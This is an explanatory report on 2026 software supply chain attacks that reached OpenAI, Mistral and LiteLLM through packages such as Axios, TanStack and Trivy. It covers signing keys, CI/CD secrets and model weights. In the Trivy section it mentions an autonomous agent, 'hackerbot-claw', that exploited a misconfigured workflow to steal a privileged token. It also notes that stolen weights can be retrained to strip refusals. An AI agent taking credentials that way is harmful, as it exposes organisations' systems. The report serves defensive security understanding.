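# Protecting model weights and release signing from transitive build dependencies

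## What can a build dependency touch inside an AI developer?

Most of the code in modern software comes from open-source packages, which other people publish for anyone to reuse. A build dependency is a package that a project fetches and runs, or includes, to build, test or release its own software. Packages rely on other packages, so a developer who chooses one usually gets several more. These extra packages are called transitive dependencies, and the developer may never have heard of them.

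In a software supply chain attack, an attacker puts malicious code into a package that other people's computers will download and run. In 2026 such attacks reached the AI companies OpenAI and Mistral. Three assets make AI developers attractive targets. A signing key lets its holder mark software as the developer's own. Deployment credentials are keys and tokens for publishing code, putting it into production or controlling cloud systems. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Which of these a dependency can reach depends mostly on where its code runs and which secrets that machine holds at the time.

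### Packages, registries and install scripts

Developers download packages from a registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A program called a package manager reads the project's list of direct dependencies (the ones the developer chose), picks a version of each, looks up what those packages require, and repeats this until nothing is missing. The list often gives a range of acceptable versions. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019), a study of npm, points out that the same project may therefore receive different code on different machines or days.

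A lockfile removes this variation by recording the exact version of every package, including the transitive ones. The package manager keeps to that record until a developer regenerates it, so security fixes don't arrive automatically either. Projects that don't pin versions install the newest one, whether or not it is safe. When attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to AI models, LiteLLM's *Security Update* warned that people who had never chosen the tool might still have installed it through another package that didn't pin its version.

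A package's maintainers are the people with the right to publish new versions of it. On npm, the first person to publish a package becomes its maintainer and can add others. Zimmermann and colleagues note that, at the time of their study, npm did not require packages to be linked to a public source repository, so a malicious release could contain code that reviewers of the source would never see. Attackers who steal a maintainer's credentials can publish without winning the maintainer's trust. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructs 12 such thefts on npm and PyPI between 2018 and 2026. In six of them the attacker held the maintainer's registry account, and in the other six only a publishing token. GitHub, which owns npm, plans to block direct publishing with tokens that bypass two-factor authentication starting around January 2027, according to its *npm install-time security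 and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026).

Some packages need to run commands during installation, such as compiling C++ code for the machine's processor, and they supply these commands in an install script. For years npm ran these scripts automatically for every direct and transitive dependency, although *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) describes the share of packages that need them as "vanishingly small". The competing package managers pnpm and Bun already blocked install scripts by default when npm began doing so with version 12 in July 2026. Developers must now approve the packages whose scripts they want to run, and GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) advises them to save the approvals alongside the project's code.

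This closes only one route, because package code also runs whenever a program or test loads the package, and many build tools are packages that the developer runs on purpose. For example, the malicious version of Mistral's Python package took effect when a program imported it, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on that attack.

A build dependency's code runs with the permissions of the person or automated job that started it. Operating systems normally grant access by user account and process, regardless of who wrote the code. JavaScript adds no further barrier. Zimmermann and colleagues explain that any third-party package has the full privileges of the whole application, which on a server or a developer's machine include access to the file system and the network. A small date-formatting package five levels down the dependency tree can read the same files as the company's own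 program.

### How many packages and maintainers a project trusts

Using data up to April 2018, Zimmermann and colleagues found that installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. In *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, Arafat (2025) counted the dependencies of 50 popular projects in each of ten package ecosystems. The npm projects averaged 83.7 dependencies, of which developers had chosen 30.9 directly, while the Python projects averaged 10.2. The counts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 134.6 for npm, so an average is a poor estimate for any one project.

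*PyPitfall* (2025) covers 378,573 Python packages and reports an average of 129.6 transitive dependencies. That figure includes a package again each time it appears in the tree, so it overstates how many distinct packages a project trusts.

Most of these counts are for individual libraries, and a finished application combines many libraries. The software auditing company Black Duck (2026) examined 947 commercial codebases and found 30% more open-source components on average than a year earlier. Positive Technologies' *Toxic Dependencies* (2026), which summarizes the same research, reports that the average rose from 911 to 1,180 components per application. Black Duck also counts copied fragments of code, which no package manager would list.

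One example in AI software is vLLM, a popular open-source inference server (a program that loads a model's weights and answers requests with them). Version 0.21.0, released in May, has 69 direct dependencies according to its package listing (vLLM, 2026), up from 57 in version 0.12.0 the previous December (PyPI Stats, *vllm*). Only 16 of the 69 are pinned to one exact version. One of the 69 is pydantic, which checks the format of data. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) found that installing pydantic brings in five packages with 14 maintainer accounts. Across all 39 Python libraries in that study, the totals were 88 packages and 128 maintainer accounts.

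*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) assembles a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that covers a whole AI system, from data collection to serving a model. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 transitive packages. Dependencies add nearly four lines of code for every line in the 48 projects themselves. The stack is a composite, and a lab that writes its own training and serving software may use much less of it.

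The number of maintainers matters because security depends on the weakest of their accounts. If each of 128 accounts independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance of at least one compromise would be 1 − 0.999¹²⁸, or about 12%. The one-in-a-thousand rate is only an illustration, and real accounts are not independent. The Shai-Hulud worms on npm, for example, used each victim to reach more packages.

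### From source code to signed release

A hypothetical example is a desktop chat app for macOS that an AI developer writes mostly in JavaScript. The app would reach users by a common route.

A build dependency's access begins on an engineer's machine. Every package that a project installs runs there, along with the engineer's own code, a code editor and its extensions. All of these can usually read what the engineer's account can read: passwords in configuration files, access keys for the source code, and perhaps a login to the company's cloud. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, analyzed machines compromised in the second Shai-Hulud attack. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 44% of them held more than ten secrets and 5% held over a hundred. The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives the totals as 6,943 machines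 and 33,185 distinct secrets, with each working secret stored in eight places on the same machine on average. These machines were victims of one attack, so the typical developer's laptop may hold fewer secrets.

The engineer then sends the code to a repository, the project's shared store of source code, on a service such as GitHub. Dependencies do not normally run at this point, but the repository contains the instructions for building the app, and the hosting service stores the secrets that the build will need. GitHub's *Secure use* guide warns that anyone who can write to a repository can read all the secrets configured in it. If a malicious package steals an engineer's access token from their machine, the attacker may be able to reach the release secrets without touching the build.

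A change in the repository starts the company's CI/CD system (continuous integration and deployment), which builds, tests and releases code automatically. Each job runs on a machine called a runner. Early in the job, the runner starts the package manager, which downloads the dependencies from the registry and runs any install scripts that the project allows. From then on, most of the code on the runner comes from outsiders, including the testing tools, the program that bundles the JavaScript into an app, and often "actions", ready-made steps that other GitHub users publish.

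The runner needs secrets, such as a token for the repository or credentials for the cloud. According to GitHub, a single compromised action could reach every secret configured on the repository and might be able to change the source code. GitHub's hosted runners are fresh virtual machines that are deleted after the job, but a company's self-hosted runner may persist, in which case malicious code from one job can still be there when the next job runs. Runners made up 59% of the compromised machines in GitGuardian's data.

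To sign the app, the runner then needs the developer's certificate and the matching private key. GitHub's guide *Sign Xcode applications* recommends storing the certificate as a GitHub secret, copying it to the runner and importing it into the keychain, where macOS keeps keys and passwords. The guide's example workflow does this before building the app, so every tool used in the build runs on the same machine as the signing key. Developers can instead keep the key away from the build by signing in a separate job. After signing, the developer needs another credential to send the app to Apple for notarization, a scan and approval that macOS checks for by default.

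Finally, a user downloads the app. macOS checks the signature and notarization, and the app starts with the user's permissions. The packages included in the build, along with any malicious ones among them, then run under the AI developer's name and may be able to reach the user's files and conversations.

The desktop app doesn't contain the model weights, because it sends its requests to the company's servers. To reach the weights, a malicious package in the app would first have to steal credentials for those servers or the storage behind them. A malicious package in the inference server would have much more direct access, since it may run in the same process that has loaded the weights. According to *PYSEC-2026-227* (2026), an entry in OSV's public vulnerability database, a now-fixed flaw in how vLLM's developers built the inference server's container image could have exposed prompts, credentials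 and model data in production.

### What the loss of each asset allows

An attacker with a stolen signing key can sign malware in the developer's name, which gives users and their computers less reason to reject it. On a Mac, the malware would still need Apple's notarization to pass the default checks.

Deployment credentials give access to systems that are already running. Depending on what a credential permits, its holder could replace a service's code, read customer data or publish a malicious update to a package. The harm also depends on how long the credential works. For cloud access, GitHub recommends replacing stored passwords with short-lived tokens that a job obtains when it runs.

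Whoever steals the weights can run the model on their own hardware, outside the developer's monitoring, and can train it further, for example to remove its refusals of dangerous requests. The developer cannot revoke a stolen copy of the weights as it could a key or password. An attacker with write access to the stored weights can instead alter the model that everyone else uses.

Security engineers call protection against theft "confidentiality" and protection against tampering "integrity". A defence may provide only one of them. SLSA, a supply chain security specification that grades how well developers protect software from tampering, focuses mainly on integrity. It divides this into source integrity (the code is what the producer intended) and build integrity (the package comes from the correct, unmodified sources and dependencies). If a malicious package copies the signing key during a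 build but leaves the app unchanged, no inspection of the finished app will reveal the theft. The attacker can then use the key for tampering later, somewhere else.

### What a signature proves

To sign an app, a program computes a hash, a short string that in practice changes completely if anyone alters even one bit of the app. It then combines the hash with the developer's private key to produce the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate from Apple links that public key to a named developer. A valid signature therefore shows that nobody has changed the file since someone with access to the private key signed it.

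A valid signature does not show that the signer was entitled to use the key, that the app matches the source code the company's engineers reviewed, or that its dependencies are free of malicious code. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, which SLSA lists as an example, the attacker compromised the build platform and inserted malicious behaviour during each build. If a developer signs the software after such a build, the signature is valid and protects the malicious version from further changes. Notarization helps only if Apple's scan recognizes the malicious code.

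The same problem is harder to solve for model weights. A developer can sign a file of weights, but Cesarano and Monperrus write that its hash "reveals nothing about the process that produced it". A user who suspects tampering in ordinary software can in principle rebuild it from source and compare the two files. But retraining a large model produces slightly different weights each time, even with the same procedure on the same machines, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering.

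## How did attacks on open-source packages reach OpenAI and Mistral?

On 31 March 2026, a job that OpenAI used to sign its macOS apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a popular JavaScript package. Six weeks later, an attack that began with another open-source project, TanStack, reached two OpenAI employees' devices and a developer's device at the French AI company Mistral. OpenAI found no evidence in either case that anyone had altered its software or seen user data, but it replaced its signing certificates both times. Mistral confirmed that attackers had got into one of its code management systems, and the attackers offered for sale what they said were about 450 of its repositories.

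Almost all public information about these incidents comes from the companies, which have reasons to play down a breach, or from the attackers, who have reasons to exaggerate it when they are selling stolen data.

### The takeover of Axios

JavaScript programs use Axios to send requests over the web. Projects download it over 100 million times a week, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*.

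The attackers spent about two weeks targeting its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, who later published a post-mortem. Solar Designer (2026) quotes it at length in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list. Someone posing as the founder of a real company invited Saayman to a Slack workspace (a group chat for teams) with the company's branding. The workspace had channels where apparent colleagues shared LinkedIn posts, and profiles of staff and other open-source maintainers that Saayman presumes were fake. The group then arranged a meeting on Microsoft Teams, where a message told him that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, thinking it was related to Teams, but it was a remote access trojan, malware that lets someone else control the machine.

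The trojan gave the attackers the maintainer's npm credentials. They also changed the account's email address to lock him out, as Help Net Security's *Axios npm packages backdoored in supply chain attack* describes.

They put the harmful code in a separate package, plain-crypto-js, a doctored copy of a well-known cryptography library. They published a first version from a throwaway account on 30 March. About 18 hours later, at 00:21 UTC on 31 March, they released Axios 1.14.1 with plain-crypto-js as a new dependency. At around 01:00, they released version 0.30.4 for projects still on the older series. Any project that installed either version received plain-crypto-js as a transitive dependency, and npm ran its install script automatically. The default that npm adopted in July would have blocked the script.

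Around 01:00, users reported the compromise on Axios's GitHub page, and the attacker used Saayman's account to delete their reports. At 01:38 another collaborator proposed a change to mark the compromised versions as unsafe, drew attention to the deleted reports and contacted npm. Both versions were gone from npm by 03:15, two hours and 54 minutes after the first one appeared.

The malicious version was available long enough to do damage. The package's 100 million weekly downloads come to about 1.7 million in that time if spread evenly, although an unknown share would have been of older, safe versions. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Huntress found signs of compromise on 135 machines. Another security company, Wiz, saw the malicious version run in 3% of affected environments.

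Security experts attribute the attack to UNC1069, a group linked to North Korea and known mainly for stealing cryptocurrency. Saayman noted that the approach matched Google's earlier description of the group's methods. Datadog Security Labs' *axios npm supply chain compromise* judges "with reasonable confidence" that the attack was unrelated to TeamPCP, the criminal group behind the attack on LiteLLM earlier that month. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the attackers were targeting OpenAI, whose signing job was one of many automated jobs that happened to install Axios that night.

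### OpenAI's signing job

In *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise*, published on 10 April 2026, ten days after the attack, OpenAI confirmed that a GitHub Actions workflow (an automated job on GitHub's CI/CD system) had downloaded and run Axios 1.14.1. The workflow was part of the signing process for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and the Atlas browser. It had access to the signing certificate and the "notarization material", the credentials for getting Apple's approval.

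A thief with both might have been able to sign malware and submit it to Apple in OpenAI's name, leaving Apple's automated scan as the main obstacle.

OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate. It cited when the malicious code ran, when the job received the certificate, the order of the job's steps, and "other mitigating factors" that it did not describe. The first three seem to form a single argument. If the workflow installed Axios before it loaded the certificate, the certificate was not yet there to steal when the install script ran.

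The strength of this argument depends on what the malware did next. A remote access trojan normally keeps running and waits for instructions, so it could in principle still have been active when the certificate arrived. OpenAI did not give the times of the steps, describe the runner or name the forensics firm it hired. The conclusion is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. OpenAI treated the certificate as compromised anyway and replaced it along with the notarization material.

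OpenAI had stronger evidence for its other findings. It reviewed every notarization made with the old signing material and found no unexpected ones. It also checked its published apps and found no unauthorized changes. The notarization review would have revealed a thief who had already used the stolen material to get Apple's approval for malware. It could not have detected one who had copied the certificate but not yet used it, or who had signed malware without notarizing it.

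OpenAI said the root cause was a misconfiguration with two parts. First, the workflow referred to an action (a ready-made step) by a "floating tag", a label such as "v2" that the action's publisher can move to newer code at any time. OpenAI could instead have used a commit hash, which always identifies the same code.

The workflow also had no minimumReleaseAge, a package manager setting that blocks versions newer than a set age. Axios 1.14.1 was removed within three hours of its release, so even a one-day minimum would have kept it out.

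OpenAI did not explain how the floating tag led to Axios being installed. Pinning an action to a commit hash keeps the action's own code from changing, but the action may install other packages when it runs, and their versions can still change unless the action has a lockfile and installs from it. The public description therefore gives stronger reason to think that a waiting period would have prevented this incident than that a commit hash would have.

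### Why OpenAI waited to revoke the certificate

A company can replace a stolen password without most users noticing, but a signing certificate is harder to replace because users have installed apps that carry the old signature.

OpenAI first rotated the certificate, meaning it switched to a new one and published new builds of its apps. But the old certificate was still valid, so anyone with a copy could still sign with it. A developer can end this by having the certificate revoked, or declared invalid. macOS then blocks new downloads and first launches of anything signed with it, including the developer's own apps.

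OpenAI delayed this second step until 8 May. It said immediate revocation could disrupt people who had not yet updated, since macOS might block their copies from opening. The delay gave users four weeks (OpenAI called it a 30-day window) to update through the apps' built-in updaters.

In the meantime, OpenAI worked with Apple to prevent anyone from notarizing new software signed with the old certificate. Apps that were already notarized kept working. If someone had signed a fake ChatGPT app with a stolen certificate, the app would have lacked notarization and macOS would have blocked it by default. OpenAI also promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any sign of misuse.

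This arrangement removed most of the risk with little disruption to users, but macOS lets people override the block, and a fake app carrying OpenAI's signature could look convincing enough for some of them to do so. The delay was reasonable only because OpenAI had reviewed the past notarizations, since blocking new ones would not have stopped a malicious app that the attackers had already gotten approved.

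Users of the four macOS apps still had to update by the deadline, after which older versions would get no more updates or support and "may not be functional". Criminals can imitate an urgent request to install new software. OpenAI told users to update only inside the apps or from its official pages, and to distrust unexpected installers that arrived by email, messages, ads or file-sharing links.

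### TanStack and the second set of certificates

On 13 May, five days after that deadline, OpenAI announced that it was replacing its certificates again.

This time the source was TanStack, a collection of free tools for building user interfaces. It is downloaded more than 177 million times a week, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. TeamPCP had hijacked the project's release process, so the malicious versions were published through its usual release channel. The campaign, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, used a worm, malware that spreads by itself. According to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the Shai-Hulud worm added malicious code to the packages of developers whose credentials the group had stolen or phished.

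OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) confirms that the attack affected two employees' devices. Through those devices, the attackers gained access to some of the internal source code repositories the employees could use. OpenAI confirmed that the attackers took "only limited credential material", and no code or other information. It found no misuse of the credentials, no further access by the attackers, and no sign that they had reached customer data or production systems.

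OpenAI did not make clear whether the stolen credentials included the signing certificates stored in the repositories. In the main text of its statement, OpenAI wrote that the repositories "included signing certificates for our products, including iOS, macOS, and Windows". The Q&A below it adds Android and describes the signing keys for all four platforms as "impacted". An attacker would need the private keys, not just the certificates, to sign anything. OpenAI would have had little reason to re-sign all its apps, as it did, unless the private keys had been exposed. But they may have been exposed without being stolen, since the statement confirms only the theft of some unspecified credentials.

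OpenAI isolated the devices and the employees' accounts, ended their login sessions and replaced every credential in the affected repositories. It also temporarily restricted the workflows that deploy its code. It again blocked new notarizations with the old macOS certificate and postponed revoking it, this time until 12 June. Windows and iOS users did not need to act. OpenAI's statement gives no revocation date for the keys on the other three platforms, and blocking notarization on macOS would not have stopped someone from using a stolen Windows key.

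The second certificate rotation forced Mac users who had updated promptly after the Axios incident to update again. Version 0.119.0 of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool, was the first to carry the certificate from the first rotation, in April, and version 0.130.0 was the last.

After the Axios incident, OpenAI sped up plans to protect the credentials in its CI/CD system, set a minimum release age in its package managers and install software that checks where new packages come from. It was introducing these controls in phases, and the two devices did not yet have the new settings. OpenAI wrote that those settings "would have prevented the download". That is plausible for a newly published package, but six weeks had not been enough to apply the settings everywhere, even at a company that had just had a serious scare.

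The attackers came closer to the signing step in March, but the May incident exposed more keys. The Axios malware ran inside a release job, on a machine that was about to receive a certificate or already had it. That job handled only macOS apps, and the order of its steps may have kept the malware from reaching the certificate. The TanStack malware ran on employees' devices that did not need to sign anything, but the employees' accounts could open repositories that held the keys for four platforms. Those keys were there all the time, not just for a few minutes during a release.

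OpenAI could have reduced the first risk by installing fewer unpinned packages in the signing job, or by signing on a separate machine. Neither step would have protected a key also stored in a repository. To reduce the second risk, the company needed to keep keys out of its repositories or limit which employees could open them. A waiting period for new packages could have helped in both cases, provided it applied to employees' devices as well as to CI/CD jobs.

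### Mistral's packages and source code

The same campaign made Mistral a source of infection as well as a victim. Mistral publishes software development kits (SDKs), packages that customers build into their own programs to use its models. In its security advisory, Mistral (2026) confirmed that the worm had led to the release of malicious SDK versions on both npm and PyPI. The company traced the incident to a developer's device and found "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure".

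The attack produced nine malicious versions of three npm packages and one malicious version, 2.4.6, of the Python package. The npm versions appeared at 22:45 UTC on 11 May, according to GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026), and were gone before 02:00. The Python version was available for about three hours that night.

The npm versions were harmless because the attackers' setup script referred to a file that did not exist. The Python version worked on Linux, where importing it started a background process that collected credentials from the places where developers usually keep them. Most servers run Linux, so the restriction did little to protect companies that had put the SDK into a product. Mistral told anyone who had installed a malicious version to clean the machine and replace every secret on it. It also advised them to check their lockfiles, caches and container images, where a copy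 could remain long after PyPI had removed the original.

Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May. Within days of the attack, an account using TeamPCP's name advertised Mistral's source code on a hacking forum. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* describes an offer of about 450 repositories (5 GB), covering training, fine-tuning, benchmarking and inference, for $25,000. The seller promised to sell to only one buyer and threatened to publish everything if nobody paid within a week. The post listed repository names that looked plausible for an AI company, such as "mistral-finetune-internal", but included no sample files or other proof.

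Mistral then confirmed part of the story in a statement to the news site BleepingComputer, quoted by TechRadar. It acknowledged that the attackers had compromised a "codebase management system" and contaminated some SDK packages "for a brief period". It also said that the data involved did not belong to its core code repositories, and that its hosted services, user data, and research and testing environments were safe.

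This goes further than the advisory, which mentions only a developer's device and the packages. Both accounts can be true if the attackers used the developer's access to enter the code system, as they did at OpenAI. But Mistral did not define "core" or confirm how many repositories the attackers copied. Repositories with names like those in the advertisement could contain code for fine-tuning models or old experiments.

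A similar claim by the same group proved roughly accurate. TeamPCP said it had taken about 3,800 internal repositories from GitHub, after a GitHub employee installed a malicious code editor extension. GitHub called that number "directionally consistent" with its own findings, as Help Net Security's *TeamPCP breached GitHub’s internal codebase via poisoned VS Code extension* (2026) reports. This makes the figure of 450 more believable, though it isn't evidence about Mistral's files.

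The advertisement listed code, not model weights, and the archive's size supports that. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up about 14 GB, nearly three times the size of the archive. The archive could hold a heavily compressed small model, but not the weights of a large one.

On 17 September, someone posted a new offer titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" on a cybercrime forum. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported the next day that Mistral denied anyone had broken into its systems. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) found that the code on sale looked much like the material from May. If so, the seller was probably offering old data again, which fits Mistral's denial. It would also mean that some of Mistral's code did leak in May and that the promise to sell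 it to a single buyer was unreliable.

By then, Australian police had arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP. Information Age's *Australian youths charged over cybercrime syndicate* quotes an FBI official who said the group's code had "potentially compromised more than a thousand organisations worldwide". The arrests may not end the attacks. KrebsOnSecurity reports that someone published the source code of the worm's third version in May, and TeamPCP then offered a $1,000 prize to whoever used it for the largest attack.

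### A later breach through an unpatched library

OpenAI's source code was exposed again in June, this time to researchers who reported what they had found. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) describes how three people from the security startup Hacktron AI got in through a flaw in libheif, an open-source image-processing tool. The flaw was accidental, not malicious code that someone had planted. OpenAI had never chosen libheif directly; its user forum ran on the discussion software Discourse, which used it.

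With help from Anthropic's Claude models, the researchers used the flaw to take control of the forum. There they found a configuration error in the login system, which OpenAI's employees also used for internal tools. They took over one employee's account and used it to reach OpenAI's internal GitHub environment. Unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that the code there included OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". The researchers reported the problem on 24 June, and OpenAI fixed it within 14 hours.

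As in the TanStack attack, the intruders went from a dependency to an employee's access, and then to the company's repositories. But here the remedy was to update the dependency sooner, whereas in March and May OpenAI's machines had installed new versions too soon. Discourse had not adopted a fix that libheif's developers had made about a year before the researchers used the flaw.

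## What happened when the compromised package was LiteLLM, a tool for AI developers?

LiteLLM is made for people who build on AI models, unlike Axios and TanStack, which are general-purpose tools that AI companies happened to use. It usually runs beside the keys that give access to those models. Attackers published malicious versions of it twice in 2026, on 24 March and 21 October. The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran in their build. In October the attacker used a key the developers had accidentally made public in May and never revoked.

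### One interface and many keys

Model providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have their own request format, so a program written for one needs changes before it can use another. LiteLLM removes most of that work by letting developers write every request in one format, which it translates for each provider. It is an open-source Python library that serves as a single gateway to more than 100 model providers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Forcepoint details TeamPCP supply chain attack* (2026). A company can also run LiteLLM as a shared server, so that all its teams' requests pass through one place where it can track spending.

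To forward a request, LiteLLM must present an API key, a secret that identifies the paying customer. A server that connects to ten providers needs credentials for all ten. Some models run on cloud platforms such as Amazon's AWS, where the same credential may also give access to databases and file storage. The security company Trend Micro describes AI proxies like LiteLLM as services that concentrate API keys and cloud credentials. A thief with an API key can run models at the customer's expense and may be able to see some of the customer's data. The key does not give access to the weights, which stay on the provider's servers.

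LiteLLM is also installed on many machines as a transitive dependency. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) names five AI frameworks that can install it this way, including MLflow and CrewAI, and reports about 3.4 million LiteLLM downloads a day.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Aqua Security maintains Trivy, a tool that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Projects often run Trivy in CI/CD jobs, so it is a build dependency and can reach the same secrets on the runner as any other.

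SOCRadar traces the attack to late February, when an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a misconfigured GitHub workflow and took a privileged access token from the Trivy project. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once. It later acknowledged that someone who still held a working credential may have seen the new ones as they came into use. Almost three weeks after the theft, TeamPCP used the access that remained. It is unclear how the group got it from whoever ran the agent.

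At 17:43 UTC on 19 March, TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 version tags on Trivy's main GitHub action to malicious code. These tags were movable labels like the one in OpenAI's signing workflow, so projects that relied on them got the malicious code without changing anything. Four minutes later, the group used Trivy's release process to publish a malicious version of the scanner.

LiteLLM's CI/CD system installed Trivy without pinning a version and picked up the malicious version. On 24 March, LiteLLM 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC, and 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. Both collected credentials from the machines they ran on, and 1.82.8 did so whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. PyPI blocked both about 40 minutes after the first appeared.

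LiteLLM reported that the attackers bypassed its release process and uploaded these versions straight to PyPI, probably through a maintainer's account, though other reports say the compromised build published them. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the advisory in the Python vulnerability database, says the upload followed the exposure of an API token through Trivy. Most likely, the malicious scanner stole a publishing token during a build and the attackers then used it from elsewhere.

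The attackers may not have needed to change LiteLLM's source code. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* confirms that no malicious code reached the main branch. People who installed LiteLLM from GitHub were safe. So were users of its official container image, because the image pinned its dependencies.

Engineers discovered the malware because a bug in it started so many processes that machines ran out of memory. They investigated the crashes and traced them to LiteLLM. Without the bug, the malicious versions might have stayed available for much longer than 40 minutes.

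LiteLLM paused its releases, brought in Google's security company Mandiant and pinned all its GitHub Actions. On 30 March it published a clean version, 1.83.0, through a new CI/CD system with isolated environments and stronger checks before release.

### What the figure of 2,500 organizations counts

In August, the security company CloudSEK reported that the attack might have exposed more than 2,500 organizations. It had obtained about 434,000 files that the attackers captured, and it worked out which organizations they came from. The Hacker News (2026) cautions in *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* that the totals "are not a victim count".

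The security company Hudson Rock obtained a 153 GB archive of the stolen data and counted 433,909 files in it, according to InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026*. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* seems to report this file count as the number of affected CI/CD pipelines, which it puts at over 430,000. Hudson Rock linked 118,829 of the files, each a snapshot of what a runner held during a job, to 2,488 corporate domains. A busy pipeline can run hundreds of times in a few days and leave a snapshot each time. SOCRadar's table lists 5,642 runs for the telecom company Orange alone, so the number of distinct pipelines is probably far below 118,829.

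Matching files to organizations involves some guesswork. The analysts looked for clues such as developers' email addresses and the names of internal servers, which can conflict. One file contained an email address from the radio company SiriusXM, but the server names showed that it came from AdsWizz, a subsidiary. Many files held passwords and keys with no sign of whose they were, so the count misses some organizations.

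SOCRadar then examined 2,188 of the organization records individually. It found that 2,085 (95%) showed data stolen before the malicious LiteLLM release on 24 March. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy release. Most of what the August headlines called the LiteLLM breach had therefore come through Trivy, and SecurityWeek later ran the headline *Trivy, Not LiteLLM Behind the 2,500 Org Compromise*. The other 103 organizations first appear on 24 March, and some of those may have been Trivy users too.

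If the analysts matched a file to the right organization, the attackers copied something from that organization, though it may not have been a usable secret. Volkswagen's entry has 2,242 pipeline runs and no secrets, while another organization's 3,459 secrets came from six files. SOCRadar rates 56% of its matches as high confidence, but even those are not evidence that anyone used what the attackers took. The records include OpenAI API keys from 157 organizations and AWS access keys from 321. The chipmaker NVIDIA is among the high-confidence matches, with 153 secrets, but a match does not confirm a breach.

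CloudSEK, Hudson Rock and SOCRadar all sell services to companies worried about leaks like this one, which gives them a reason to publicize large numbers. The 2,500 figure is best read as a rough count of organizations that had reason to investigate and replace their secrets.

### Mercor and other confirmed victims

The clearest case of harm in the AI industry is Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion that supplies AI companies with training data. Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it. According to InfoStealers' *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches*, Meta then paused a major contract with the company, and several groups filed class-action lawsuits.

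The size of Mercor's loss is less certain. InfoStealers cites reports that attackers took about 4 terabytes, including 939 GB of source code and records on more than 40,000 contractors that contained Social Security numbers and biometric data. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have sold the data to Chinese companies. Hudson Rock found Mercor's keys for Anthropic's models and several internal services among the captured files. Based on the stolen data rather than on findings from Mercor's own investigators, it thinks the attackers used credentials like these to get in.

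The stolen material may also have included methods for training AI models. So an AI lab could lose sensitive information through a supplier's dependencies even if the lab had never installed LiteLLM or Trivy.

The European Commission's case is better documented, though it involved Trivy rather than LiteLLM. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) summarizes the findings of CERT-EU, the security team for EU institutions. Attackers stole keys to the Commission's AWS account through Trivy on 19 March. The Commission's monitoring raised alerts on 24 March, and the attackers lost access the next day, after taking 340 GB of data.

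Attackers published two malicious versions of the communications company Telnyx's Python SDK on 27 March, three days after the LiteLLM releases. Hudson Rock found Telnyx's GitHub tokens and container registry passwords in the stolen files. Telnyx confirmed the malicious versions and said its platform and customer data were safe. In this way, stolen publishing credentials can turn a victim into the source of the next attack, as Trivy's stolen token had done to LiteLLM.

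Wiz researchers told Assured Intelligence (2026) that they saw stolen secrets being used from separate machines, sometimes within 24 hours of the theft. The security company Sophos later confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used credentials from TeamPCP. SOCRadar treats the TanStack and Mistral compromises in May as later waves of the same campaign, but does not trace them to credentials stolen in March.

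### The key that LiteLLM never revoked

LiteLLM's second compromise began with a mistake by the company, according to its own account in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026). On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM added a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents wrote code changes and proposed them on GitHub. The company noticed quickly, overwrote the change to hide the file, and identified the exposed keys as needing revocation. But it did not revoke the master key, which still worked for anyone who had copied it.

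On 10 October, four and a half months later, an attacker used the key to enter the platform. The agents needed a GitHub token to propose their changes. LiteLLM had used one from the account of its GitHub organization's owner, though it could have created a separate account for the agents with few permissions. The attacker took this token and gained full control of all the company's GitHub repositories. GitHub treats tokens of this type as having already passed two-factor authentication, so it did not require further proof of identity before sensitive actions.

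The attacker then ran CI/CD jobs that collected more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. They also got into several other internal systems, where they looked mainly for keys to model providers. In March, by contrast, LiteLLM was one of many Trivy users the attackers reached, and Trend Micro judged that their campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure.

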